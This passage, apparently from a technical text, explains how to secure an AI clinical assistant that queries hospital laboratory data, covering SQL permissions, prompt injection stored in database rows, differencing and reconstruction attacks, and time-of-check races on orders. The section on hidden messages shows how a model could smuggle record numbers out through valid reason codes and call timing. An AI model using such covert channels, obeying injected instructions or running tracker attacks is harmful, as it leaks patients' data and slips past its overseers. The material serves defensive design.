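A row rule also depends on which user is making the query. Frees points out that this usually requires separate credentials, and a separate set of connections, for each group of users. As a shortcut, many applications log in with one shared account, store the user's or patient's identifier in a session setting and write a rule that refers to the setting. That can work when programmers write all the queries, but not when a model writes them, because a query can change the setting and so select a different patient's rows.

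### M3 and Text2SQL

M3 is a Model Context Protocol server that lets a model query MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The full database covers about 365,000 people and 546,000 hospital stays. M3 has general tools that describe the tables and run SQL, and ready-made clinical tools for common requests such as laboratory results.

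M3's design has three layers of protection. A user has to log in, and the server checks a signed token before it runs a database tool. The server then parses each query with sqlparse and blocks anything other than a SELECT. It also caps the size of each result and the number of requests per user.

These are reasonable choices, but the read-only limit rests on a parser, the kind of check that failed in Postgres MCP Pro. Al Attrach and colleagues say they haven't tested the protections against attackers and leave formal security testing to future work. The risk depends on where M3 runs. On a researcher's own computer, it uses a 100-patient sample in SQLite, which stores the database in a single file and has no user accounts, so account permissions can't stop a write that the parser misses. The researcher could, however, download the sample again if it were damaged. The full database is on Google's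 BigQuery service, which does control access by account.

The team tested M3 on the small sample. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 94 of 100 questions correctly, and gpt-oss-20B, an open model that ran on a laptop, answered 93. The open model did worse on 100 questions that the database couldn't answer, declining only 69 of them. In twelve cases it ran a valid query but mislabeled the result. When asked for invoice numbers, for example, it returned the identifiers of billing events. All these queries were read-only and within the user's rights.

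*Large language model chatbot-based text-to-SQL application for database analyses in liver diseases* (Far, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller system at UCSF, Text2SQL, which answers questions about a single table of 2,420 patients with liver cancer. The model, GPT-4o, receives a description of the table, some sample rows, a few worked examples and the conversation so far. It writes a query and the system runs it. If the database reports an error, the model gets the error message and tries again.

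This validation step checks syntax, so a query that deletes the table can pass it. The safety of the data therefore depends on the controls around the model. Under what Far and colleagues call shared responsibility, the service that hosts the model meets HIPAA's requirements, and the university provides access controls, logging and network isolation. Another hospital that copied the chatbot without those controls would not get the same protection.

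Two of the system's features also need care when used in other systems. The sample rows put data from the table into the prompt even when the question doesn't require it, and invented rows in the same format would work nearly as well. Error messages can also contain data, because a database that fails to convert a value into a number often quotes the value.

Clinicians wrote 30 test questions, and one version of Text2SQL produced correct SQL for 19 and the other for 16. A common error was choosing the wrong one of two similar columns, such as a liver score at the time of transplant instead of the score before it. These figures can't be compared directly with M3's, because the questions, models and scoring all differed.

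### Writing the query without reading the data

A read-only query can still return a hidden instruction if the table holds free text. The model may then follow the instruction in its next query.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, work through this problem for an agent that writes SQL and then analyses the results with Python code. An attacker might control the question, the contents of the database or both. In the unprotected version, the model reads each result before deciding what to do next, so text in a database row can change what it does.

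Their safer version separates writing the query from reading the data. The model sees the user's question and writes the SQL and the Python code. The database runs the query, the code turns the rows into a table or chart, and the user sees the result. No model reads the rows, so an instruction stored in them can't influence one.

This removes the agent's feedback, so it can't notice that a query returned nothing or used the wrong column, and then try again. Text2SQL's retries and much of M3's usefulness depend on that feedback. If the builder restores it by letting a model judge whether the answer is good enough, the risk of injection returns.

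The user's question can still contain an attack, so the Python code has to run in a sandbox. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concede that the sandbox doesn't stop information from leaving the database through the analysis and the charts, which exist to show data to the user. They worry less about the SQL than about the Python, partly because databases let an administrator define access rights, but this only helps if someone has done so.

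Frees proposes giving the model only a short sample of the result, typically 10 to 100 rows, along with the total count, mainly to save space in the model's input. The user's application fetches the full result separately. The sample lets the model catch many of its own mistakes, but it can also contain an injected instruction, so this approach is safe only for columns that can't hold free text.

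### A SQL tool for the metformin assistant

The metformin assistant can answer its usual question with `get_latest_egfr`. Suppose the hospital also wants it to answer questions about a patient's earlier results, such as how quickly her eGFR has fallen, and gives it a tool that runs SQL on a PostgreSQL copy of the laboratory data.

The mediator logs in as `assistant_07`, an account that owns nothing and belongs to no other role. It has several such accounts and gives each open session its own. When a clinician opens a chart, the mediator uses a separate connection, which never carries the model's queries, to record the account and the patient in a table called `open_charts`. An administrator has already set up the rest:

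```
GRANT SELECT ON lab_results, open_charts TO view_owner;

ALTER TABLE lab_results ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY open_chart_only ON lab_results
  FOR SELECT TO view_owner
  USING (patient_id = (SELECT o.patient_id FROM open_charts o
                       WHERE o.account = current_user));

CREATE VIEW patient_egfr WITH (security_barrier) AS
  SELECT patient_id, value AS egfr, unit, collected
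  FROM lab_results WHERE test = 'eGFR';
ALTER VIEW patient_egfr OWNER TO view_owner;

GRANT SELECT ON patient_egfr TO assistant_07;
```

The view has four columns and includes only eGFR tests. The `security_barrier` option makes PostgreSQL apply the eGFR filter before it runs any conditions from the model's query that might reveal the hidden rows. If the laboratory takes its units from a fixed list, none of the columns holds free text, so the model can safely read the results and correct its own queries.

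The policy allows only rows for the patient whose chart is open. `current_user` is the account that runs the query, and the SQL the model writes can't change it to another session's account. If `open_charts` has no entry for the account, the policy fails closed and the query returns no rows.

The view belongs to `view_owner`, a separate role that doesn't own the `lab_results` table and that nobody logs in as. PostgreSQL normally applies the row rules for the view's owner. If the owner of `lab_results` also owned the view, no row rule would apply, and the model could read every patient's eGFR.

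The mediator sets the remaining limits itself. It sends each query as a prepared statement in a read-only transaction, stops reading after 50 rows and cancels the query after five seconds. It times the query itself because a query can change PostgreSQL's time limit. It also caps the total size of a result, since one row can hold a lot of text. If it cuts a result short, it tells the model, which might otherwise treat the first 50 rows as the patient's whole history. When the session ends, the mediator closes the connection before it gives the account to anyone else.

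Now suppose patient 1234567's chart is open and the model sends this query, perhaps because it has confused two patients:

```
SELECT egfr, collected FROM patient_egfr
WHERE patient_id = '7654321';
```

The query is a single SELECT on a permitted view and changes nothing, so the parser, the read-only transaction and the account's privileges all allow it. Row-level security removes the other patient's rows, so the result is empty. The tool's description should make clear that the view covers only the open chart, or the model may report that patient 7654321 has never had an eGFR.

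The next query tries to raise a low result:

```
UPDATE patient_egfr SET egfr = 62
WHERE collected = '2026-12-04';
```

The parser should reject this because it isn't a SELECT. If the parser had a flaw like those in September's bulletins, the read-only transaction should block the change. If the query also ended the transaction, PostgreSQL would still block the change because `assistant_07` has no right to update anything. Limiting the account to a view wouldn't be enough without that restriction, because PostgreSQL passes changes made through a simple view to the underlying table.

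The third query is meant to compare results from different dates, but it refers to the view six times without stating how the copies relate to each other. If the patient has 40 results, the database has to count 40⁶, or about four billion, combinations. The query only reads data and stays within the open chart, and the row cap doesn't help because the query would return a single row. The mediator's time limit stops it after five seconds.

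None of these layers would stop a query that returns the patient's highest eGFR when the clinician asked for the latest. If yesterday's result was 38 and the highest was 62, the query would return 62, and the account is allowed to read both results. This may mislead the clinician, but a metformin order would still fail because the mediator reads the latest eGFR again before filing the order.

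## What can leak through permitted answers

Suppose a ward clerk is allowed to use the metformin assistant but not to see laboratory results. She asks for an order and the mediator refuses it. She now knows that the patient's latest eGFR is either below 45 or more than 90 days old. The system worked as designed, and it could avoid revealing anything about the results only by giving the same reply to every request.

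Every useful answer reveals some information, and a recipient can combine several answers to learn more. Denning and Denning, in *Data Security*, therefore distinguish access controls, which regulate the data a user may read or write, from inference controls, which stop a user from deducing confidential facts from a carefully chosen series of statistics. A mediator can have excellent access controls but lack inference controls.

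### Two counts that reveal one diagnosis

Imagine an assistant for hospital managers that can only count patients. Because a small count may point to a particular person, the mediator hides any count below 5. One manager knows that her neighbour is on a certain ward, and she knows his date of birth. She asks for two counts:

```
patients on the ward with the diagnosis                  7
the same, without anyone born on 14 March 1962           6
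```

Both counts pass the rule. Subtracting one from the other shows that exactly one patient with the diagnosis was born on that date. If the neighbour is the only patient on the ward born on that date, he has the diagnosis. The manager can check whether he is the only one by counting all the ward's patients and then all those not born on that date. Counts of 24 and 23, for example, would confirm it.

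Statisticians call this differencing. In *The Tracker* (1979), Denning, Denning and Schwartz worked out how much it can reveal. To learn a hidden count of people who are both A and B, a questioner asks for the count of A and the count of "A and not B", then subtracts. They call "A and not B" the tracker. The method also works on sums. In their invented university database, the women's salaries total $90,000, and the total without female computer science professors is $75,000. The only such professor therefore earns $15,000.

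A stricter rule would also hide counts close to the size of the whole ward, but the same subtraction gets around it. If the ward has *n* patients and the smallest permitted count is *k*, any group of between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* patients can be used as a "general tracker" to recover any hidden count. On this ward of 24, with a minimum of 5, the group needs 10 to 14 members. Suppose there are 13 men and 11 women. The manager asks how many patients are men *or* match her neighbour's birthday and diagnosis, and gets 13. She asks the same question with women in place of men and gets 12. The answers add up to 25, one more than the number of patients, so one patient matches. Every count she used is between 5 and 19, so the stricter rule would allow it.

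Finding a tracker takes little effort. Denning and colleagues cite a medical database in which ten or fewer characteristics identified 98 of 100 randomly chosen records. Someone who knows ten facts about a patient could find a tracker within 1,024 queries. Typing that many queries was tedious for a person, but an agent could run them in minutes. Raising the minimum count far enough to rule out general trackers would make the database nearly useless for statistics, and other trackers might still work.

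*SAFENLIDB* (2025) lists this kind of subtraction among the attacks on systems that let people query databases in ordinary language. It also describes a method in which the attacker shifts a boundary value in a query and watches for a change in the result. If a tool reveals whether a patient's eGFR is below any number the user picks, seven answers are enough to find the eGFR, provided it is a whole number from 0 to 127.

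### Rebuilding a database from blurred answers

In 2003, Dinur and Nissim proved that adding a little error to every count isn't enough to protect the data. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, explain the result with a database in which each person has one secret, such as whether they have a disease. The attacker already knows everything else in the records and asks how many people in various groups have the disease.

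The first theorem covers an attacker who can ask about every possible group. If no answer is off by more than *E*, the attacker can recover the secrets of all but 4*E* people. With 100 patients and errors of up to 5, the attacker can recover the secrets of at least 80.

The attacker picks any list of 100 secrets that fits every answer to within 5. Suppose this list is wrong about more than 20 patients. It must then be wrong in the same direction about more than 10 of them, for example by marking them healthy when they are ill. One of the attacker's questions was about exactly that group. The true count for the group is within 5 of the answer the attacker received, but the list's count differs from the true count by more than 10, so it can't also be within 5 of that answer. This contradicts how the attacker chose the list, so the list is wrong about at most 20 patients.

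For 100 patients, this attack takes 2¹⁰⁰ questions, far too many for any computer. The second theorem is more worrying in practice because its attack needs only a number of random questions proportional to the number of patients. Linear programming, a standard technique, then finds the secrets quickly. The attack recovers most of them if the errors are well below the square root of the number of patients, which is 10 for a database of 100 patients and 100 for a database of 10,000.

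*Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) tested the method in simulations. With 100 records and noisy answers, the method recovered more than 95% of the secrets after 1,150 queries and more than 99% after 2,050. Some of Cohen's co-authors also used such attacks against Diffix, a commercial system built to protect the data behind its statistics. The US Census Bureau changed how it protects its published figures because of a demonstration it carried out in 2018.

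*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) objects that the theory doesn't make every database uniquely recoverable, because many different databases can be consistent with the same statistics. That is a fair point about a short list of published tables, but it is less reassuring when an assistant lets users choose their own questions, since each new answer can rule out more of the alternatives. The ward manager also had no interest in recovering the whole database, because she needed only a few exact answers.

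### Adding enough noise

Differential privacy is the main remedy for statistics. It limits how much any one person's record can affect the answers. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, introduced the definition in 2006 under the name ε-indistinguishability. Take any two databases *x* and *x′* that differ in one person's record, and any possible answer *t*. A randomised method of answering is ε-differentially private if

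```
Pr[answer is t, given x]  ≤  e^ε × Pr[answer is t, given x′]
```

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.5, the factor e^ε is about 1.65. If an attacker already knows every other patient's diagnosis and thinks there is a 50% chance that the neighbour has the disease, one answer can raise that estimate to at most about 62%.

To achieve this for a count, the mediator adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero and makes larger values exponentially less likely. The spread of the noise depends on how much one person can change the answer. As NIST's *Counting Queries* explains, one person can change a count by at most 1, whatever condition the query uses, so the noise has a scale of 1/ε. Changing one record therefore shifts the probability curve of the noisy answer by at most 1, which at this scale changes the probability of any answer by a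 factor of at most e^ε.

At ε = 0.5, the noise has a scale of 2. The answer is off by 2 on average and falls within 6 of the true count about 95% of the time. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or 2.83, although Dwork and colleagues' paper treats the two as equal. The manager's counts of 7 and 6 might now come back as 9.1 and 4.8. The true difference is 1, but the noise in her subtraction has a standard deviation of 4.

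She could try asking the same question 100 times and averaging the replies. If each reply had fresh noise, the average would have a standard deviation of only 0.28, and rounding it would give the true count about nine times out of ten. Each answer therefore has to use up part of a privacy budget. The values of ε add up, so 100 answers at 0.5 would bring the total to 50, and at that level the guarantee is worthless. With a total budget of 1, the mediator can give two answers at 0.5 and must then refuse. It could instead plan for ten counts within the same budget, but each would need noise with a scale of 10.

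The privacy budget covers all queries on the data, so the mediator has to keep one running total across users and conversations. If every conversation started with a fresh budget, a user could open more conversations, and two users could pool their answers. The mediator must also set ε itself. Google's open-source library adds an `ANON_COUNT` function to PostgreSQL that takes ε as an argument, so a model that writes its own SQL could set ε to 1,000 and get an almost exact count.

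Hospitals that buy such a system should check the supplier's figures, because a product can truthfully advertise differential privacy while using an ε so large that it protects almost nothing. When NIST, the US standards agency, announced its final guidelines on evaluating differential privacy guarantees in 2025, it described the technology as relatively mature but lacking in standards.

This method suits research and management. If 400 metformin patients are overdue for their yearly eGFR, an error of 6 won't change how many appointments the hospital plans, but on a ward with seven cases, the same error makes the count almost useless.

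Differential privacy can't help with the care of one patient, because it is designed to hide the fact the clinician needs. If an eGFR can range from 0 to 120, replacing one patient's value can change the answer by up to 120, so at ε = 0.5 the noise needs a scale of 240. A true value of 38 could easily come back as 200 or −150.

### When the agent puts the pieces together

For individual care, the mediator has to return exact values, which together can also reveal information it would have withheld. Suppose a scheduling assistant can read a patient's medicines and appointments but not her diagnoses. Her medicines include folic acid, which doctors prescribe for several reasons, and her appointments include a cancelled X-ray. Together, these suggest that she is pregnant, and the model may include that in a reply meant to be helpful.

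*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) studies how an agent doing its assigned task can infer a sensitive fact from several tool results that don't reveal it individually, even when nobody has tampered with the tools, the prompt or the data. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberate version, in which a user spreads the disclosure over several legitimate queries. It adds that as results pile up in a long session, the model may lose track of a restriction it followed earlier. An agent might also carry out a differencing attack by accident. If the mediator hides a small count, the agent may look for another way to answer and recover the count by subtracting one larger count from another.

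In *Agents That Know Too Much*, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) recommend information-flow control to builders who can adopt only one advanced protection. Software labels each value and passes the label on to any new value that it contributes to. Before any result goes to a user or another system, the software checks the result's labels against a policy. Of the mechanisms they survey, only this one covers both leaks by combination and inferences across a whole session.

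Labels work well for a simple rule, such as blocking web searches once a session has read patient data. Rules about inference are harder to write, because someone has to realise beforehand that folic acid and a cancelled X-ray together suggest a pregnancy. *From Guardrails to Compilers*, by Zheng, Chua and colleagues, proposes checking an agent's whole plan before it runs, so that software can reject a forbidden combination of individually permitted calls. The paper offers a design but no working system, and someone would still have to list the forbidden combinations.

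For most hospitals, the practical remedy is to offer fewer functions in each session. A scheduling assistant that can't read a patient's medicines, for example, can't combine them with the appointments to infer something that neither reveals alone.

### Messages hidden in valid codes

An altered model, or one that follows a planted instruction, can also use permitted requests to send data out. Suppose an assistant sends orders to an outside pharmacy, each with one of 16 reason codes, and the mediator checks that the code is on the list. If the model can choose any of the 16, its choice carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and 40 orders carry 160 bits.

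A ten-digit record number needs about 33.2 bits, so 160 bits are enough for four of them. The model could represent each number as nine codes and send all four in 36 orders. Lampson's confinement problem covers leaks like this one, in which an accomplice at the pharmacy who knew the scheme could read the record numbers while the mediator's log would show only valid codes.

The capacity depends on how much the model can choose:

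| Arrangement | Bits per call | Calls | Total bits | Ten-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 codes, choice of 8 pharmacies | 7 | 40 | 280 | 8 |
| 16 codes, one pharmacy | 4 | 40 | 160 | 4 |
| 2 codes, one pharmacy | 1 | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| 16 codes, one pharmacy, 5 calls a day | 4 | 5 | 20 a day | 4 in a week |
| Mediator sets the code, one pharmacy | 0 from the code | 40 | 0 from the codes | 0 from the codes |

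These are upper limits. A model that has to choose a medically plausible code has less freedom, and strange choices may attract attention.

Fixed formats reduce the capacity most. A 200-character comment made only of letters and spaces could hold about 950 bits, or 28 record numbers, so the mediator should first remove free text from outgoing messages, then fill in as many fields as it can from the record. Even with every field fixed, the model still controls whether and when it makes a call. If the pharmacy can see in which minute of the hour an order arrives, the timing alone can carry 5.9 bits, more than the reason code did. Sending orders in batches at set times removes most of that.

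A rate limit only slows the leak. At five calls a day, the model needs a week to send the four numbers, which gives staff more time to notice that something is wrong.

Restricting the model to one recipient removes the 3 bits it could send by choosing among eight pharmacies. It also limits who can read the hidden data. If orders go only to the hospital's own EHR, an outsider needs access to the EHR or to something it passes on.

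The metformin assistant has very little room for such messages. Its eGFR function takes no arguments, and the mediator can fill in the patient, the drug and a standard starting dose. The chat window is the weak point. If it automatically loads images from web addresses that the model writes, the model can put an eGFR in an address, and the clinician's browser will send it to whoever runs the site. The window should display the model's output as plain text.

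### What the model's host receives

Patient data can leave the hospital without any attack or hidden code. If an outside company hosts the model, the prompts sent to that company include everything the clinician types and everything the mediator returns. Because the application resends the conversation after every tool call, an eGFR returned at the start may go out several times. The firewall can't prevent this because the assistant can't work without a connection to the model.

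Summary-only tools such as AgentScore send less. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell if a particular patient's data had been in the set. The strongest attacker, which saw both the exchanges with the tools and the finished checklist, had an average AUROC of 0.509, barely better than guessing. When it flagged only its most confident cases, at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, it correctly flagged 5.5% of members, compared with 1% for guessing. The leak is small on average, but it may be larger for a few unusual patients.

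A contract can forbid the company hosting the model from training on prompts, require it to delete data after a set time, restrict which staff and subcontractors have access, and oblige it to report a breach. Under HIPAA, a hospital generally needs a contract called a business associate agreement before an outside company handles identifiable patient data on its behalf. With or without a contract, the company receives the same data. The hospital also has few ways to check that the company deleted it, and an intruder at the company isn't bound by the contract.

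De-identification removes identifying details from the data that leaves the hospital. This is easy for the metformin assistant, because the mediator already has the patient's identity from the open chart and the model doesn't need a name or record number. The model doesn't need the exact test date either, and HIPAA's simplest method of de-identification requires removing dates more specific than a year. Replacing the date with "12 days old" doesn't help, since the host can count back from when the request arrived. The mediator could return only the eGFR and a statement that the result is recent enough.

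Longer records are much harder to anonymize. Removing the name from a full chart isn't enough if ten characteristics can single out nearly every patient in a medical database. Clinical notes can also identify a patient by describing a rare disease or an accident that appeared in the local news. The clinician may also type the patient's name into her question, so the application has to screen her text as well as the mediator's results.

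With local hosting, no outside company handles the data, and Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues recommend it to reduce the remaining risk from their summaries. The hospital then has to protect the prompts and logs itself, and it may have to accept a less capable model. Local hosting also doesn't limit what users can deduce from the answers, so the manager who subtracted 6 from 7 would still learn her neighbour's diagnosis.

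## Checking each proposed change before it is made

An assistant that reads only what it should can still propose a harmful order, so the mediator tests every proposed change before filing it. The metformin rule requires the latest eGFR to be at least 45 and no more than 90 days old. But the laboratory can file a new result after the test, so an order that passed may no longer be allowed when the mediator writes it to the record.

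### A definition of admissibility

Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, defines the test as a function of the system's state *s* and the proposed action *a*:

```
Adm(s, a) = true or false
```

For the metformin assistant, *s* is the hospital's record at one instant, including every eGFR and its date, and *a* is "create a metformin order for patient 1234567". Adm(s, a) is true if the latest eGFR in *s* meets both limits. An order that is admissible at noon may no longer be admissible at one o'clock.

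Two more functions describe what the software does with a request:

```
D(s, a) = Allow, Refuse or Escalate      the decision
T(s, a) = the state after the action     the transition
```

Escalating leaves the record unchanged and queues the request for a person to decide. D has to agree with Adm, so it may allow only admissible actions and refuse only inadmissible ones. It escalates when the software can't determine whether an action is admissible.

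Keeping Adm and D separate helps locate mistakes. If the mediator accepts any eGFR within the limits instead of checking the latest one, D is faulty. If the hospital forgot to require a diagnosis of diabetes, Adm is faulty, and better code in the mediator won't fix that.

A system preserves admissibility if Adm(s, a) is true in the state s from which each action a takes effect. It isn't enough for Adm to have been true when the mediator made its decision.

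### Split and atomic checks

A split check leaves a gap between the decision and the change, while an atomic check combines them in one indivisible step. This is how a split check can go wrong:

```
s     latest eGFR is 52, 12 days old         Adm(s, a) = true
      dec(a):   the mediator reads 52 and records "Allow"
      e:        the laboratory files a new eGFR of 27
s*    latest eGFR is 27, from today          Adm(s*, a) = false
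      exec(a):  the mediator writes the order
```

The patient now has an order for a drug that is contraindicated at her eGFR. The mediator applied the right rule to her eGFR, but that value was out of date by the time the mediator acted.

Fernandez uses a trace like this to prove that no split system can guarantee admissibility, whereas an atomic system can. The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that some outside event can make an allowed action inadmissible, as the result of 27 does here. The second is that the system can't foresee, block or delay outside events, which may arrive at any point between decision and action. Under these assumptions, the sequence above can occur in any split system, and it ends with an inadmissible order.

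In an atomic system, the laboratory's result comes either before or after the mediator's single step. If it comes after, the mediator writes the order while the eGFR is still 52, so the order is admissible. If it comes before, the mediator reads 27 and refuses or escalates. The mediator therefore never writes the order in state *s\**.

A more detailed rule doesn't help a split system, because D already gives the right answer for the state it is given. Checking again just before the write doesn't solve the problem either, since a result can still arrive between the last check and the write.

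An atomic check cannot catch a result that arrives after the order is written. If the eGFR of 27 arrives a second after the mediator writes the metformin order, the patient is in the same danger as in the trace, although the order was admissible when written. The hospital therefore also needs an alert for low eGFR results in patients with an active metformin order.

### The repair with a database transaction

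If orders and laboratory results are in the same database, the mediator can put its check and its write in one serializable transaction. The database may then run many transactions at once, but the outcome must be the same as if they had run one at a time in some order. If no such order exists, PostgreSQL cancels one of the transactions, and the program has to retry it.

```
-- the mediator
BEGIN ISOLATION LEVEL SERIALIZABLE;
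SELECT value, collected FROM lab_results
 WHERE patient_id = '1234567' AND test = 'eGFR'
 ORDER BY collected DESC LIMIT 1;
-- if the result fails either limit: ROLLBACK and refuse
INSERT INTO orders (patient_id, drug) VALUES ('1234567', 'metformin');
COMMIT;

-- the laboratory system
BEGIN ISOLATION LEVEL SERIALIZABLE;
INSERT INTO lab_results (patient_id, test, value, collected)
 VALUES ('1234567', 'eGFR', 27, now());
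SELECT order_id FROM orders
 WHERE patient_id = '1234567' AND drug = 'metformin';
-- if there is an order: alert the prescriber after the commit
COMMIT;
```

Suppose the two transactions overlap, so that the mediator reads 52 and the laboratory system finds no metformin order. If the transactions had run one after the other, the second would have seen the change made by the first. Neither saw the other's change, so PostgreSQL cancels one. If it cancels the mediator's transaction, the mediator tries again, reads 27 and refuses the order. If it cancels the laboratory's, the laboratory system tries again, finds the order and alerts the prescriber.

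The laboratory's transaction has to search for orders as well as add the 27. If it only added the 27, everything both transactions read would be consistent with the order coming first and the result second. PostgreSQL could then accept the order even if the 27 had reached the record a moment earlier, because serializability doesn't require the sequence of transactions to match real time. Making only the mediator's transaction serializable is therefore not enough.

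Another option is a lock that both programs respect. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested one on a similar problem in PostgreSQL, where an agent may delete a file only if nothing else refers to it. A check on the file's own row missed a reference stored in another table in all 100 trials. Adding a search of that table to the delete command stopped the deletion when the reference was already there. It failed in all 100 trials when the deletion and the addition of the reference overlapped, because the search could use a view of the data from before the reference arrived. The deletion was safe once both programs locked the file's row first and the agent searched for references in a new command after getting the lock. The median time for a deletion rose from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. The researchers didn't try serializable transactions on this problem.

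In a hospital, the laboratory system and the mediator would each lock the patient's row before filing anything. To avoid changing the laboratory's own software, an administrator can add a database trigger that takes the lock whenever a result arrives. Either way, the hospital needs permission to alter the database behind the EHR, which many hospitals don't have.

### Why a version check on the order misses the new result

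A mediator that reaches the EHR only through FHIR can't run those transactions, but it can use FHIR's own version check. When it updates a resource, it can send an `If-Match` header with the version it last read. HAPI FHIR's *REST Operations*, a guide to an open-source FHIR library, gives an example in which the server updates a patient's details only if they are still at version 3, and otherwise returns an error. Microsoft's *REST API capabilities in the FHIR service in Azure Health Data Services* describes the same check in a commercial service.

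This prevents two programs from overwriting each other's changes to one resource. In the metformin case, though, the order is a MedicationRequest and the eGFR is an Observation. Suppose the order already exists as a draft and the mediator activates it:

```
PUT /MedicationRequest/881
If-Match: W/"1"
```

The laboratory has just filed the new eGFR of 27. That added an Observation but left the draft order at version 1, so the version check passes and the order becomes active. Checking the version of the old eGFR wouldn't help, because the new result is stored in a separate Observation and the old one, with the value 52, hasn't changed. If the mediator creates the order with a POST, there is no earlier version of the order to check.

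Fernandez calls such systems partially atomic because the check and the write are inseparable for the order itself, but the rule also depends on data outside the order.

A workaround is to keep a small marker resource for each patient, which the laboratory interface updates in the same FHIR transaction as every new eGFR. The mediator reads the marker's version first and the eGFR second. It then sends one transaction that creates the order and updates the marker only if the marker's version hasn't changed. If a new result has been filed since the mediator read the marker, the whole transaction fails. This depends on every route for filing results updating the marker and on the server enforcing version checks inside transactions, which the hospital should test.

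If the laboratory interface can't be changed, the mediator can read the eGFR again immediately after writing the order. If the server returns current data, this second reading will include any result that reached the record before the order. The mediator can then cancel the order and tell the clinician. This leaves a bad order in place briefly, so it is safe only if the EHR doesn't send new orders to the pharmacy at once.

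A version check can also be too strict, because it fails after any change to the resource, including a corrected spelling. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, a version check blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe after a harmless change, while a check of the actual conditions blocked none. The mediator should record the version itself rather than rely on the model to report it, because a wrong guess can happen to match the new version. In the same tests, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a version other than the one it had been shown in 43.7% of its proposals.

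### How much the theorem proves

The danger Fernandez describes is an old one that operating-system researchers call a time-of-check to time-of-use race. In the standard example, a program checks a file's permissions, but somebody swaps the file before the program opens it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) names *Mind the Gap* (2025) as the first study devoted to this race in language-model agents. One of that study's countermeasures rewrites the user's request so that the agent confirms the current state immediately before acting. This shortens the gap, but the check and the action are still separate steps, and the model has to follow the rewritten request.

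The proof adds little to the definitions, because a split system is defined as one in which outside events can occur between decision and action, and the theorem assumes that a harmful event can occur in that gap. Fernandez accepts that locks and transactions make a check atomic, so the theorem is not an argument against an ordinary database that uses them properly.

The race can also be much rarer than the worst-case assumption suggests. Suppose a patient has one new eGFR a day, at a random time, and the mediator takes 50 milliseconds from check to write. The result has about a one in 1.7 million chance of landing in that gap, and most results wouldn't change the decision anyway. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, 45.5% of all trials with an ordinary check-then-write ended in an unsafe change when the researchers forced changes into the gap, compared with at most 0.2% when changes arrived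 at random times.

The theorem is most useful for systems in which the check and the write can't share a transaction. Fernandez includes several common permission systems among these, such as Open Policy Agent, a separate program that returns whether an action is allowed and leaves the caller to act on the result. Giving such a program fresher data shortens the gap but doesn't close it.

The only system he classes as fully atomic in his comparison is his own Agent Control Protocol, which issues and uses up a one-time token in a single step relative to its own ledger. If the eGFR results are in the EHR and not in that ledger, the protocol seems only partially atomic for the metformin rule by his own definition.

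### Why approval needs a second check

Human approval delays a proposed change by minutes or hours rather than milliseconds. If a clinician takes two hours to approve the metformin order, and the patient has one new eGFR result a day at a random time, the chance that a new result arrives before approval is one in twelve.

When the mediator escalates an order, it stores the request and waits for a clinician to approve it. The record may change in the meantime, so her approval can't rely on the earlier check. Fernandez applies the same trace to the clinician's decision and proves that escalation preserves admissibility only if the final check and the write happen as a single atomic step.

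Approvals can fail in other ways too. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In five, the product relied on an approval after the facts behind it had changed. For example, a product ran a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments the user hadn't been shown.

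A version check doesn't catch a withdrawn approval, because the withdrawal doesn't change the resource. Checking each condition separately can also fail. Suppose Dr Adams approves metformin on Monday, when the latest eGFR is 52. On Tuesday a result of 46 arrives, and Dr Baker approves the order on that basis but then withdraws her approval. A mediator might check whether any approval is still in force and whether anyone approved the order on the basis of the latest eGFR. Both checks would pass, although no doctor currently approves the order at 46. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires a single approval to meet every condition.

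*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) separates an approval, which records a person's decision, from an allowance, which is the software's permission to act on it now. Some of the researchers work for runctrl.ai, a vendor. In their example, an agent that may approve insurance claims below $5,000 approves one for $4,800. A revised estimate then raises the claim to $7,200. The approval stays in the log, but the allowance lapses and the payment waits for a senior reviewer. The old allowance stays invalid even if the estimate later returns to $4,800.

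For the metformin order, the steps could be:

1. The mediator checks the rule and shows the clinician the exact order, with the eGFR of 52 and its date.
2. When she approves, the mediator stores her name, the order, the result she saw and an expiry time.
3. Just before writing, in the same transaction, the mediator confirms that the order matches the approved one and that nobody has used or withdrawn the approval. It also reads the latest eGFR again.
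4. If the eGFR is now 27, the mediator refuses. If it is 48, the order still meets the rule, but the mediator asks her again because she approved it on the basis of a different result.

If approvals and orders are in different systems, they can't share a transaction. Santos-Grueiro suggests a reservation, which is a short-lived, single-use permission for one exact action. The system that holds the record uses up the reservation in the same step as the write. A clinician who withdraws her approval can't cancel a reservation already issued, so if reservations last 60 seconds, the write can still happen up to about a minute after she withdraws. This is worse than a shared transaction, but the hospital knows the maximum delay.

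*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) separates systems that can hold an action until someone approves it from those that only receive a report afterwards and so can't stop it. Even a system that waits may lack the information to check whether the resource has changed since the update was suggested. dennispatterson (2018) raised this problem in *docs / Issue #452 Managing resource contention* for CDS Hooks, a standard that lets outside services show clinicians suggested changes inside the EHR. A suggested update had no equivalent of `If-Match`, so another program could change the resource before the clinician accepted the suggestion.

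### What the mediator can inspect

The kidney rule tests only the current state of the record. A mediator can inspect four other aspects of a proposed order, and each test misses something:

| Aspect | Question for the metformin order | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
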